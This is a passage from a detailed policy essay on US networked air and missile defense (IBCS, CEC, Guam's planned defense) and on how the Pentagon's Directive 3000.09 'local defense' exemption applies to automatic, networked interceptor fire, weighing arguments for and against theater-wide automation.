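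In a controlled developmental test in November 2022, a Patriot interceptor hit a cruise-missile target with no Patriot radar on the network. The Army had built the original Patriot battery around that radar, which normally tracks the target and sends course corrections to the interceptor in flight. Other equipment had to do both. The shot is the Army's closest counterpart to a Navy engage-on-remote shot, although the term doesn't fit perfectly because an IBCS launcher has no sensor of its own.

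The Army is also connecting the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), a 360-degree successor to the Patriot radar, to IBCS. In August 2025, soldiers used its data in a live firing in which a PAC-3 MSE successfully engaged a target standing in for an aircraft or cruise missile. *Integrated Battle Command System tested by U.S. Army at White Sands Missile* (Taylor, 2025) reports that this was the first live firing with production-line IBCS hardware. Earlier tests had used prototypes.

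The most demanding of the published flight tests took place on October 2, 2025. Pierce (2025) reports in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* that soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, used IBCS against two maneuvering cruise missiles "in a contested environment," which usually means jamming or other interference. They destroyed each missile with the first interceptor fired at it.

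These tests show that the basic arrangement works, but they provide much less evidence of its reliability. A system that hits only half the time would still hit two out of two targets in a quarter of its trials. The crews also knew that an attack was coming, and the targets flew over a military range where the Army can keep other aircraft away. A live shot under those conditions tests whether the network can guide an interceptor, but not whether soldiers would recognize an airliner, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, in a crowded sky.

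### The maker's claims and the official reports

Northrop Grumman announced on November 8, 2022, that IBCS was ready for fielding after ten months of trials (European Security & Defence, *IBCS ready for fielding following the completion of trials*, 2022). The company also says that IBCS helps soldiers "make more informed and faster decisions" (Defense Daily, *Army Completes Final Assessment During IOT&E For Northrop Grumman's IBCS*). Neither claim comes with figures on how long decisions took or how often they were right.

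The Pentagon's testers do have such data but publish few results. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the full initial operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022. In its three main parts, soldiers fought simulated air battles on real equipment, tracked real aircraft for long periods and took part in three missile flight tests. A separate team attacked the network electronically, as hackers might. DOT&E found the testing adequate to judge whether the system was effective, but put its verdict in a classified report in March 2023.

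The unclassified pages show that the testers found faults, because DOT&E told the Army to correct deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections. The Army approved full-rate production the following month anyway, but at first released the equipment only to a test battalion in the United States. A year later, DOT&E repeated the recommendation and left its evaluation unchanged. Readers without a clearance can't tell whether the faults were minor software bugs or affected which tracks the network showed and how it labeled them.

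A delayed follow-on test began in June 2025 to support decisions on whether to release IBCS to operational Patriot battalions and whether to send it to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Pierce calls the October 2025 shots the culmination of this test, but DOT&E expected it to continue until early 2026 because the simulation software had problems that the program couldn't fully fix in time. DOT&E therefore postponed its assessment of effectiveness and planned to classify that one too.

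An army can't launch fifty missiles at a test range while airliners and friendly fighters cross the same airspace, so it has to simulate most of a saturation attack on a computer. If the simulated threats behave unrealistically, the Army learns little about the situation in which it would most want automatic fire. DOT&E has asked for better simulation tools in each annual report since fiscal 2022. It describes the Army's 2023 campaign of joint tests as almost entirely simulated, and the Patriot launchers in those tests were imitations.

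In recent reports on the defense of Guam, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined who will run and staff a network that combines equipment from several services.

### Fielding in Poland and South Korea

On December 18, 2025, Poland, an IBCS customer, became the first country to declare an IBCS-equipped Patriot force fully operational. The force is Poland's first Patriot battalion, which has two batteries connected through IBCS. The U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025) reported this four days later. Verkkouutiset's *Puolan Patriot-ohjukset täydessä valmiudessa*, a Finnish report, adds that Poland intends to use IBCS for its medium- and short-range air defenses and to connect its new F-35 fighters. A readiness declaration means that a government considers the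 equipment, crews and training complete, but it doesn't show how the battalion performed in any test.

The first operational American unit to receive IBCS, the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Regiment, at Fort Bliss in Texas, got it later, in December 2024, and its soldiers spent much of the next year testing it. In March 2026, the Army had a new short-range launcher, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC), in South Korea for an exercise. The launcher was already connected to IBCS, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys IFPC air defense system in South Korea* (2026).

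On November 18, 2026, Battery D of the 6th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, also in South Korea, became the first US Patriot battery certified on IBCS. Portal Obronny, citing the Eighth Army, the US Army's command in South Korea, reports that the crew operated radars and launchers separately from the control station during the certification. More batteries from the battalion were to follow within weeks.

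The main threat to US bases in South Korea is North Korean ballistic missiles, the kind of target for which crews began using Patriot's automatic mode in 1991. But South Korea also has busy civilian airports and a large air force, so the IBCS network there will also track many aircraft that nobody should shoot at.

### Connecting the services' networks

IBCS and CEC began as separate networks, and each works mainly with its own service's equipment. The Army took an early step toward joining them in 2021 at Project Convergence, a series of large experiments with the other services. According to a U.S. Department of Defense article on a later round, engineers linked the IBCS network with the "composite tracking networks" of the Army's partners, which means CEC on the Navy's side. With such a link, an Army launcher could in principle use a track based partly on a ship's data, and vice versa.

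Chris Wehmeier, an official in the Army's air defense modernization team, concluded from the 2021 experiment that "technology is catching up to the concept." In 2022, the Army made the experiment more realistic by putting greater distances between sensors and shooters, adding more connections and replacing commercial communications equipment with military equipment. Such experiments show that two networks can exchange tracks, but not how often the joined network produces two tracks for one aircraft. This is a known risk even between ships that all run CEC, and it is greater when each service has its own software, coordinate grid and rules for identification.

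A third network, C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications), supports defense against long-range ballistic missiles. It belongs to the Missile Defense Agency, which develops such defenses for the Pentagon, and connects sensors spread across oceans. According to DOT&E, these include ship radars, large fixed radars in the early-warning network, a transportable radar called AN/TPY-2, and the Army's LTAMDS.

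C2BMC also supports engage on remote. In a November 2020 test near Hawaii, the destroyer USS *John Finn* used track data from other sensors, sent through C2BMC, to fire an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor that destroyed a mock intercontinental missile. The distances were far greater than in the Navy's CEC trials of the 1990s, but identification was easier in one respect because nothing civilian flies like a ballistic missile warhead, although a space launch can resemble one in its first minutes.

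### The unfinished defense of Guam

The Pentagon plans to bring these networks together permanently on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific with a large air base and a naval base. It decided in fiscal 2022 to build the Guam Defense System, which GAO describes as a persistent defense in all directions against quickly changing threats. The plan combined Navy and Army equipment from the start. Defense Daily's *GAO Reveals More Guam Defense Details* lists mobile, land-based versions of Aegis, SM-3 and SM-6 missiles, and IBCS.

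Separate software, the Joint Integrated Battle Manager, is supposed to join the services' systems into one defense. It was still in development when officials at the conference described in the U.S. Army's *GDS Summit advances integrated air and missile defense of Guam* discussed who, as its future user, should give the developers regular feedback.

The plan for Guam's defense has changed more than once. As of August 2024, the Pentagon intended to spread the system across 16 sites. It planned to deploy the first new elements in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and the last by fiscal 2032, according to Marianas Variety's *Guam faces ‘unresolved challenges’ with missile defense*. On January 7, 2025, a Pentagon memo altered the design and canceled a new radar, the TPY-6, as Defense Daily's *GAO Reveals DoD Changed Guam Missile Defense Architecture, Canceled TPY-6 Radar* reports. Construction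 had begun by late 2025. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Guam Defense System* (2025), its founder, Riki Ellison, describes visiting a site for a mixed Army battalion and another for Aegis.

Most of the air defenses now on Guam are older. A temporary Army unit had operated THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) there since 2013. THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles at altitudes of up to 150 kilometers. On October 16, 2026, the Army replaced the unit with a permanent battalion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. makes Thaad unit in Guam permanent as North Korea, China threats*. The new battalion has the same name as the one that tested IBCS in Texas and New Mexico, the 3rd Battalion of the 43rd Regiment, but its announced task is to take over the THAAD mission. The Army eventually wants IBCS to replace THAAD's command posts as well as Patriot's.

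The Army has not yet shown that some of the equipment meant for Guam works together. It planned to test its new Sentinel A4 radar and the IFPC launcher together, because the radar is largely meant to supply that launcher with tracks. It then separated the two tests by six weeks to keep to the radar's production schedule. DOT&E objected and noted that the Army planned to use only one production-standard radar alongside two prototypes. With separate tests, each system could pass without anyone measuring how well the radar's tracks serve the launcher.

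In December 2024, GAO reported that the Pentagon had not defined operational requirements for Guam's missile defense system. In May 2025, it reported that the services disagreed over who would operate and maintain which parts of the system. Air Force Times' *No clear plan for supporting Guam missile defense system, GAO finds* (2025) describes a resulting delay. In June 2023, the deputy secretary of defense gave the Army 120 days to work out how many people the system would need, but the Army still had no number in August 2024 because it was waiting for a decision on which service would lead.

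The dispute is about staffing and upkeep rather than who may order a shot, but the two issues are hard to separate. A destroyer's captain activates automatic fire and also commands and trains the crew that watches it. On Guam, the radar, the launcher and the software that connects them may belong to different services, and the Pentagon had not yet decided which services would supply the crews.

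## What US policy means by local defense

Any launcher on Guam that can pick its own targets comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, whichever service crews it. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three top Pentagon officials, a step called senior review, unless it fits one of a few exemptions. The exemption that matters most for air defense covers operator-supervised weapons used for "local defense." The Pentagon put that phrase into the directive in 2012 and kept it in 2023, when it added networks to the exemption, but neither version defines the phrase.

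### How the wording changed

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements," according to Breaking Defense. The passage on local defense changed as follows:

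| Element | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Human-supervised autonomous weapon systems | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Purpose | "Local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same words |
| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | The same for installations "with personnel," plus "networked defense where the autonomous weapon system is not co-located with the installation" |
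| Ships, aircraft and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |

The new terms for people and operators make little practical difference. "Materiel" means military equipment, which plainly includes missiles and arguably includes piloted aircraft. Breaking Defense raised the same problem with enemy tanks, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, saw "a lot of vagueness there." Limiting automatic fire to munitions was one of the five conditions for a lone crew, and the exemption therefore doesn't clearly require it.

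The additions about networks matter more. On a plain reading of the 2012 wording, a destroyer that automatically fired at a missile aimed at a nearby carrier was not providing "onboard defense" of the carrier. The 2023 wording covers that shot because the carrier has a crew, provided the two ships defend each other as a network. A weapon defending a base no longer has to be on the base. The directive doesn't define "networked," so the word could refer to a distant radar, a distant launcher or both.

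Breaking Defense also concluded that the human supervisor and the weapon no longer have to be in the same place, and that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. The directive supports this less than the article suggests. The phrase about co-location concerns the distance between the weapon and the base, and neither version required the operator to stand next to the weapon. Both versions also define a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," even when the system fails, and both count jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. A launcher that keeps choosing targets after its only supervisor loses contact hardly meets that definition.

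Still, the 2023 version has no explicit rule for a lost connection. The 2012 version had one, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact.

### The words that stayed

"Local" can describe what is under attack, such as one base or one ship. It can also describe where the defense takes place, which would limit how far away the weapon may be. Once the Pentagon had allowed weapons away from the base, the weapon no longer had to be on the base under the second reading, but it might still have to be nearby.

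The rest of the directive gives mixed evidence on how much the word "local" matters. A separate exemption, added in 2023, covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it includes neither "local" nor the limit to time-critical or saturation attacks. Kallenborn remarked of that exemption that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." Since the drafters left "local" out of that exemption, they presumably meant it as a restriction where they kept it. But the directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review also omits the word from its question about defending crewed platforms and installations. An official who relied on the chart alone would never ask whether a defense was local. The chart is only an aid, so the policy paragraph should carry more weight.

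The limit to time-critical or saturation attacks is also unchanged, and an attack need only be one or the other. A network that detects a missile earlier may give the crew more time, which makes it harder to call the attack time-critical. A large attack can still count as saturation, because fifty missiles can overwhelm a crew that has several minutes to respond. The directive sets no threshold for either kind, in seconds or in number of missiles.

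The policy also kept the requirement for operator supervision, but it doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise. An officer may watch one gun or thirty launchers, provided that the officer can intervene in time. The exemption therefore requires designers to build and test that ability, not just put somebody at a screen.

### An exemption from review is not an order to fire

The 2012 version stated that supervised weapons "may be used to select and engage targets" for local defense, which reads like permission. The 2023 version instead lists them among weapons that "do not require the senior review." This exemption lets a weapon skip one step in the Pentagon's approval process but does not authorize anyone to launch it.

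Senior officials must approve the weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," that the design accounts for risks to objects that are not targets, and that operators can switch functions on and off. The 2012 version of the policy listed 11 such requirements across the two stages, and the 2023 version lists 14.

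An exempt weapon still has to go through ordinary procurement, realistic testing and a legal review. Its operators must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. A commander can be stricter than the directive, as the Army is with its C-RAM guns.

The opposite mistake, also common, is to think that Pentagon policy requires a person to authorize each engagement. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said so in 2021. Gregory Allen replied in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor any of its other policies contained such a requirement. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires very senior officials to approve some of them.

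Those signatures appear to be hard to get, or at least program managers have avoided asking for them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had even tried to go through it. By early 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons. The lack of a known review gives anyone who builds a networked defense a strong reason to describe it as local. It doesn't prove that every weapon fitted an exemption, because the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

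### Three cases

The wording is easier to judge when applied to specific engagements. In each case below, a computer selects and engages missiles by itself, an operator can stop it, and the attack is time-critical or large enough to saturate the defense.

| Case | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A ship fires on another ship's track to save itself | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| A launcher 50 kilometers away defends a base | Unclear | Exempt, with no stated limit on distance |
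| A network picks shooters to protect a region | Hard to fit | Unclear for bases and crewed ships, not exempt for cities |

In the first case, a headland hides a cruise missile from the destroyer it is about to hit. A second ship tracks the missile, and the destroyer's Auto-Special rule triggers a launch based on the composite track. The 2023 exemption covers this shot because the destroyer has a crew and is defending itself, and the exemption includes "onboard and/or networked" defense. The 2012 wording probably covered it too, because the weapon was on board and the text did not specify where the radar had to be.

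The Pentagon seems to have written the new language about bases for the second case. Fifty kilometers is roughly the spread of the 2020 IBCS tests. The directive now allows the launcher to be off the base, but nothing in its wording distinguishes 50 kilometers from 300. The launcher may also be able to hit missiles heading somewhere else. The exemption clearly covers shots that protect the base, but it doesn't automatically cover everything inside the launcher's engagement envelope.

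For the third case, suppose software connects twenty launchers and six ships, ranks every incoming missile and assigns each one to the best-placed shooter. A supporter could argue that a theater is a collection of bases and ships, so if the exemption covers the networked defense of each one, it should cover the defense of all of them together. On this view, the software only decides which launcher fires. The objection is that "local" would then exclude nothing, since any theater defense can be divided into the defense of particular sites.

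The objection is the more convincing of the two, but the wording doesn't settle the dispute over bases and crewed ships. It is clearer about the rest of the region. The exemption covers installations and platforms, not territory, so it doesn't extend to automatically intercepting a missile heading for a city or a power station with no military base nearby. It also covers only the interception of attacks, so it would exclude an automatic strike on the enemy's launch site, a use that Williams appears to envisage for IBCS.

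A program office that is unsure whether its weapon needs senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created partly to advise on that question. The directive also requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that programs document any decision that an exemption applies. Written answers to the second and third cases may therefore already exist, but the Pentagon hasn't published any.

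### Is a command network a weapon system?

IBCS has no warhead, and the 2023 directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to work. A network fits this definition when launchers are attached to it, but not on its own.

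It makes more sense to assess the network and its launchers together than separately. If the network chooses the targets and the launchers only carry out its commands, neither part both selects and fires. Assessed separately, neither would count as an autonomous weapon, even though together they fire automatically. The phrase "not co-located with the installation," however, suits a battery that stands in one place better than a network that stretches across a theater, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of batteries. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that definitions built around the individual weapon are under strain now that autonomy may lie in a "larger mesh" of connected platforms.

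If a person selects every target, the combined system is semi-autonomous and falls under a different exemption, which doesn't mention local defense. The software may then detect, identify and prioritize targets and time the shot. The operator may also approve a "specific target group," such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class. An officer who approves an attack on the twelve missiles now on the screen has therefore selected targets, while activating a rule against any cruise missile that appears in the next hour doesn't count as selecting them.

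The 2023 version allows this easier route only if the weapon has no mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously. Patriot has an automatic mode, so it does not qualify, even when a battery's soldiers always use the semiautomatic setting. A network with an automatic mode would not qualify either, even if nobody had yet switched that mode on.

### When a modified system needs a new review

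Connecting an old weapon to a network changes how it works, but that alone doesn't always lead to a review. The 2023 directive has separate rules for weapons that have passed a senior review and weapons that have never had one.

- A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.
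- A weapon that has never been through senior review needs one after a modification only if its intended use falls outside the exemptions.

Aegis and Patriot belong to the second group, as far as the public record shows. The Army can therefore replace a Patriot battery's control station with IBCS, change the software that forms its tracks and keep an automatic mode without senior review, as long as it intends that mode for local defense. If it intends the same launchers to protect a whole region automatically, whether it needs senior review depends on what "local" means.

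Commanders must also get specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. This matters for Aegis because a captain can change what the weapon defends by editing a doctrine statement. A captain who widens a rule to protect a neighboring crewed ship on the same network stays within the 2023 wording. An area commander who had every ship in a theater activate such a rule would be much closer to the third case.

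The testing requirement is separate and also covers exempt weapons. The services must test changes made after a weapon's first operational test and watch for changes in design or environment that call for more testing.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but hasn't been released. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future envisions a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the results.

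The doctrine concerns targeting in general, and Bloomberg did not report any change to the exemption for local defense. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That assurance is about AI, but Directive 3000.09 applies to any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself. An automatic mode that runs on fixed rules, as Patriot's has since the 1980s, counts as autonomous under the directive even if nobody calls it AI.

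On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The memorandum gives no instructions on local defense, networked weapons or the exemptions from senior review.

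The 90 days ran out on September 3. According to RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов*, a Russian report that cites the Washington Post, there was still no new version at the end of that month. There was no public sign of one by early December either, so the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can read.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed for faster approval of requests to use counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November 5 memo tells officials to record any delay or denial of such a request as a "risk of inaction." An official who took the same attitude toward networked air defense would be inclined to read "local" broadly.

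Some members of Congress want to slow the rewrite or limit what it can change. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on June 12 that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. The proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into federal law, which, unlike the directive, the Pentagon could not change without Congress.

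## The case for letting automation follow the network

The Pentagon's directive leaves open whether a computer may fire automatically to protect a whole theater. The most permissive answer is that it may, wherever the network can provide a fire-control-quality track. The parts of this argument come from different authors, most of whom call only for connected radars and launchers, not for software that fires.

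### The same missile, seen better

Armed forces accept automatic fire at close range partly because the target is usually an unmanned munition. That reason still applies when the missile is 100 kilometers away and heading for someone else. The tracking data may even be better, because a well-placed second radar makes the track more accurate and maintains it if the first radar loses the missile.

A network can also find the missile earlier, which leaves time for a second shot. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, a crew with time to fire only once must launch two together to reach 96 percent. With more time, the crew can launch one, check the result and launch another only after a miss.

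| Method | Chance of stopping the missile | Average interceptors used |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | 80% | 1 |
| Two at once | 96% | 2 |
| One, then another after a miss | 96% | 1.2 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 99.2% | 1.24 |

Air defenders can fire one interceptor at each incoming missile and a second only if the first misses, a method called shoot-look-shoot. Against 100 missiles, this uses about 120 interceptors, compared with 200 if they fire two at each missile from the start. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), a study for JINSA, a Washington institute that advocates close US-Israeli military ties, reports that American and Israeli forces could choose between the two methods when they defended Israel in June 2025. The saving depends on a radar that can tell a hit from a miss and on having enough time between shots.

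A rule that allows automatic fire only in defense of the firing ship can therefore keep the ship with the better track from firing automatically. Suppose a missile is heading for destroyer A, which lies behind a headland and will detect it only at the last moment, while destroyer B, farther out, already has a good composite track. The rule forbids B's computer to fire, even though A could still shoot if B missed. That leaves A's computer to fire late, on one radar's data, with no second chance. If each ship hits 80 percent of the time, leaving B out raises the missile's chance of getting through from 4 percent to 20 percent. A rule that limited automatic fire to defending a battery's own base would have the same effect on land.

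The 2023 directive already avoids this result for two crewed ships on one network. The argument matters more for a whole region and for commanders who set stricter rules of their own.

It also has a gap, because B's officers could order the same shot by hand, with the same track and the same 80 percent chance. The network improves the shot whoever orders it, so a case for automatic fire needs a further premise, that people cannot match interceptors to missiles fast enough. If six launchers can each reach all of ten incoming missiles, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to assign one launcher to each missile. Only software can compare them, but it can also show its best plan to an officer for approval. The number of combinations therefore justifies automatic planning, but it justifies automatic fire only if approval takes too long.

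### Who wants integration and who wants automatic fire

Matthew Isler, a retired US Air Force brigadier general, argues in detail for integration in a May 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. He wants command systems to use data from any sensor to choose the best available shooter by geometry, priority and the number of interceptors left. "The network becomes the fire-control system," he writes. Isler was deputy commander of the air component at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East. According to his author note, he now leads international business development and strategy in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East for Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS.

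Isler wants governments to delegate authority to people in advance, because allies disagree about who may order a strike and what their radar data may be used for. He does not ask for software that fires weapons. Laird (2026), in *From Kill Chain to Kill Web*, calls Isler's assessment well grounded and connects it to the older idea of a "kill web," in which commanders can combine any suitable sensor and weapon instead of relying on a fixed chain.

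Companies with products to sell make similar arguments. In *A New Era in Air and Missile Defense*, Spillman, a retired Army brigadier general writing for Northrop Grumman, promotes IBCS. He starts from the problem that people must decide quickly in airspace that also holds friendly and civilian aircraft. Zoldi reports in *Homeland Protection at Speed‑and‑Scale* that Lockheed Martin, which makes PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors, is pitching a defense that links space sensors, several layers of interceptors and networked command. Neither company is a neutral judge of how much integration the Pentagon should buy, though their interest in selling it doesn't refute the case for it.

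Williams, the Army official, comes closer to supporting automatic fire than any of them. He described "automated engagement or rapid-human decision" as possible uses of IBCS, but he didn't argue for the automated option.

The policy half of the argument has better support. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy requires an informed human decision before the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot. In his example, Phalanx, a commander authorizes the system's use, an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats to handle, and both decisions count as human judgment.

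Horowitz's reasoning extends easily to networked defense, though he doesn't discuss it. If a captain exercises judgment by activating a gun's automatic mode, an area commander could do the same by activating a rule for thirty launchers. Horowitz already applies the idea beyond the defense of ships and bases, to a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers.

That example also shows the limit of the argument, because an aircraft that hunts bombers on its own would need senior review. Horowitz's reasoning shows that the Pentagon could approve automatic fire across a theater without abandoning its principles, but it gives no reason to skip the review by calling such fire local. He also expects autonomy to work best in "cleaner" surroundings, which a theater full of airliners and allied jets would not provide.

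### What the Iranian attacks showed

Two wars have tested networked defense on a large scale. Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days in June 2025. Cicurel reports that American and Israeli forces tried to stop 322 of them and destroyed 273 of those, or 85 percent. Another 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure, and the rest probably failed in flight or fell on open ground.

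Israel's Arrow missile defense system combined data from both countries' forces and recommended which units should fire, at what, and in what order. This is very close to what supporters of integration want, but Arrow only made recommendations, and joint command teams coordinated the shots. The 85 percent success rate is good evidence for shared tracks and common planning, but not evidence that the defense would have done better without people.

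The defense of Israel also used up interceptors quickly. American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, so the two batteries in Israel could fire 96 before reloading.

In the larger war that began on February 28, 2026, more than a dozen countries had come under attack by late March from about 3,770 Iranian drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and 28 cruise missiles. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) reports that the defenders intercepted over 90 percent. It gives much of the credit to years of work linking warning systems and radars, but also credits extra batteries sent before the war and strikes on Iranian launchers. Coordination sometimes broke down, most seriously on March 1, when Kuwaiti air defenses shot down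 three American fighters.

Iran also attacked the network itself, damaging radars and communications equipment at seven US military sites. A launcher that can use another unit's radar can keep firing after its own is destroyed. But the region had few large radars to begin with, and Cicurel warns that losing even a small number weakens the whole defense, because poorer tracking can force crews to fire more interceptors at each missile.

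The pressure of numbers was greatest at the start. Iran launched more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day and fewer than 30 a day in the second week. The shortage of interceptors kept getting worse:

- Patriot: The US stock fell from 2,330 before the war to 1,030 at the April ceasefire, according to CSIS estimates in KIRO 7's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*. After more fighting in July, Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, put it below 1,000.
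- THAAD: Park estimated that about 250 were left in July, and CSIS's prewar figure was 452, so US forces had used about 45 percent. Unnamed officials gave a much higher share, nearly 80 percent, to Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (2026), in *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*.

New THAAD interceptors will not arrive soon. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, US forces received their most recent delivery in August 2023, and the next is expected by April 2027.

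Supporters of automatic allocation can point to both large raids and scarce interceptors, but the two problems call for different remedies. When hundreds of missiles arrive in a day, crews may fall behind, which is a reason to let software fire. When interceptors are scarce, commanders have a reason to choose each shot carefully, which became easier once the raids were smaller. Even a small raid can be hard to sort, however. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that by late July, Iran was mixing attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles. A defender who fires a Patriot at a drone may lack one for the missile behind it.

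The shortage was also uneven. Cicurel estimates that by late March Bahrain had used about 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent each, and Qatar about 40 percent. Saudi Arabia had used about 10 percent of its interceptors of all types. He therefore recommends that Central Command assign each incoming missile to the best available system, regardless of which country it threatens. That would help only where one country's battery can reach a missile aimed at its neighbor, so some of the imbalance would remain until somebody moved the launchers.

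### Choosing whom to protect

The main objection to this view is that similar targets can require different decisions. When a missile is about to hit a ship, there is no need to choose what Phalanx should defend, since only the ship is at risk and the gun's shells are cheap. A network with twelve interceptors left and twenty missiles on the way has to leave something undefended. Better tracks would show more precisely where each missile will land, but not whether a barracks matters more than a radar that warns five countries.

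Commanders in both countries have made such choices:

- In October 2024, Israel evacuated several bases, concentrated its Arrow interceptors on radars and other key sites, and let some missiles hit elsewhere.
- In March 2026, Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged that their forces were letting some cluster bomblets fall in order to save interceptors for larger warheads.
- By July 2026, US commanders were declining to shoot at missiles and drones heading for unpopulated parts of their own bases, according to an NBC report cited by Winkie and Cohen (2026), in *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle*. A year earlier, an American Patriot unit had defended Al Udeid, a mostly evacuated base in Qatar.

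In the war's first week, Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had predicted the American change. She told Military Times that before US forces ran out of interceptors, they would have to stop trying to intercept everything (*'Race of attrition'*, 2026).

Supporters can reply that commanders are able to set such priorities in advance and to some extent already do. Mail.ru's *NBC выяснил, почему военные США не сбивают часть иранских ракет*, a Russian summary of the NBC report, describes crews who train to hold fire when a missile's calculated path ends in water or thinly populated land, and dates the practice to the first days of the war. Software could apply that rule at least as consistently as a tired crew.

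It could also handle harder choices if a commander gave it the values. Suppose one missile is heading for an air base worth 10 points and another for a depot worth 3, and each interceptor again has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If the crew must fire before seeing any results, a second interceptor helps only when the first misses:

| Shot | Value it adds |
|---|---|
| First at the missile heading for the base | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 |
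| First at the missile heading for the depot | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Second at the missile heading for the base | 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 |
| Second at the missile heading for the depot | 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48 |

The software fires an interceptor whenever the shot would add more value than saving the interceptor for later. If the commander values a saved interceptor at 1 point, the software fires three interceptors. At 2 points, it fires two, one at each missile. At 3 points, it fires one and leaves the depot undefended. The calculation is easy, but the commander has to supply three values, and choosing them takes judgment.

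Setting those values is human judgment before the use of force, in Horowitz's sense. A commander can set them calmly, with advice, and leave a written record, which an officer cannot do when missiles are minutes away. This is a good reply for raids that the planners foresaw.

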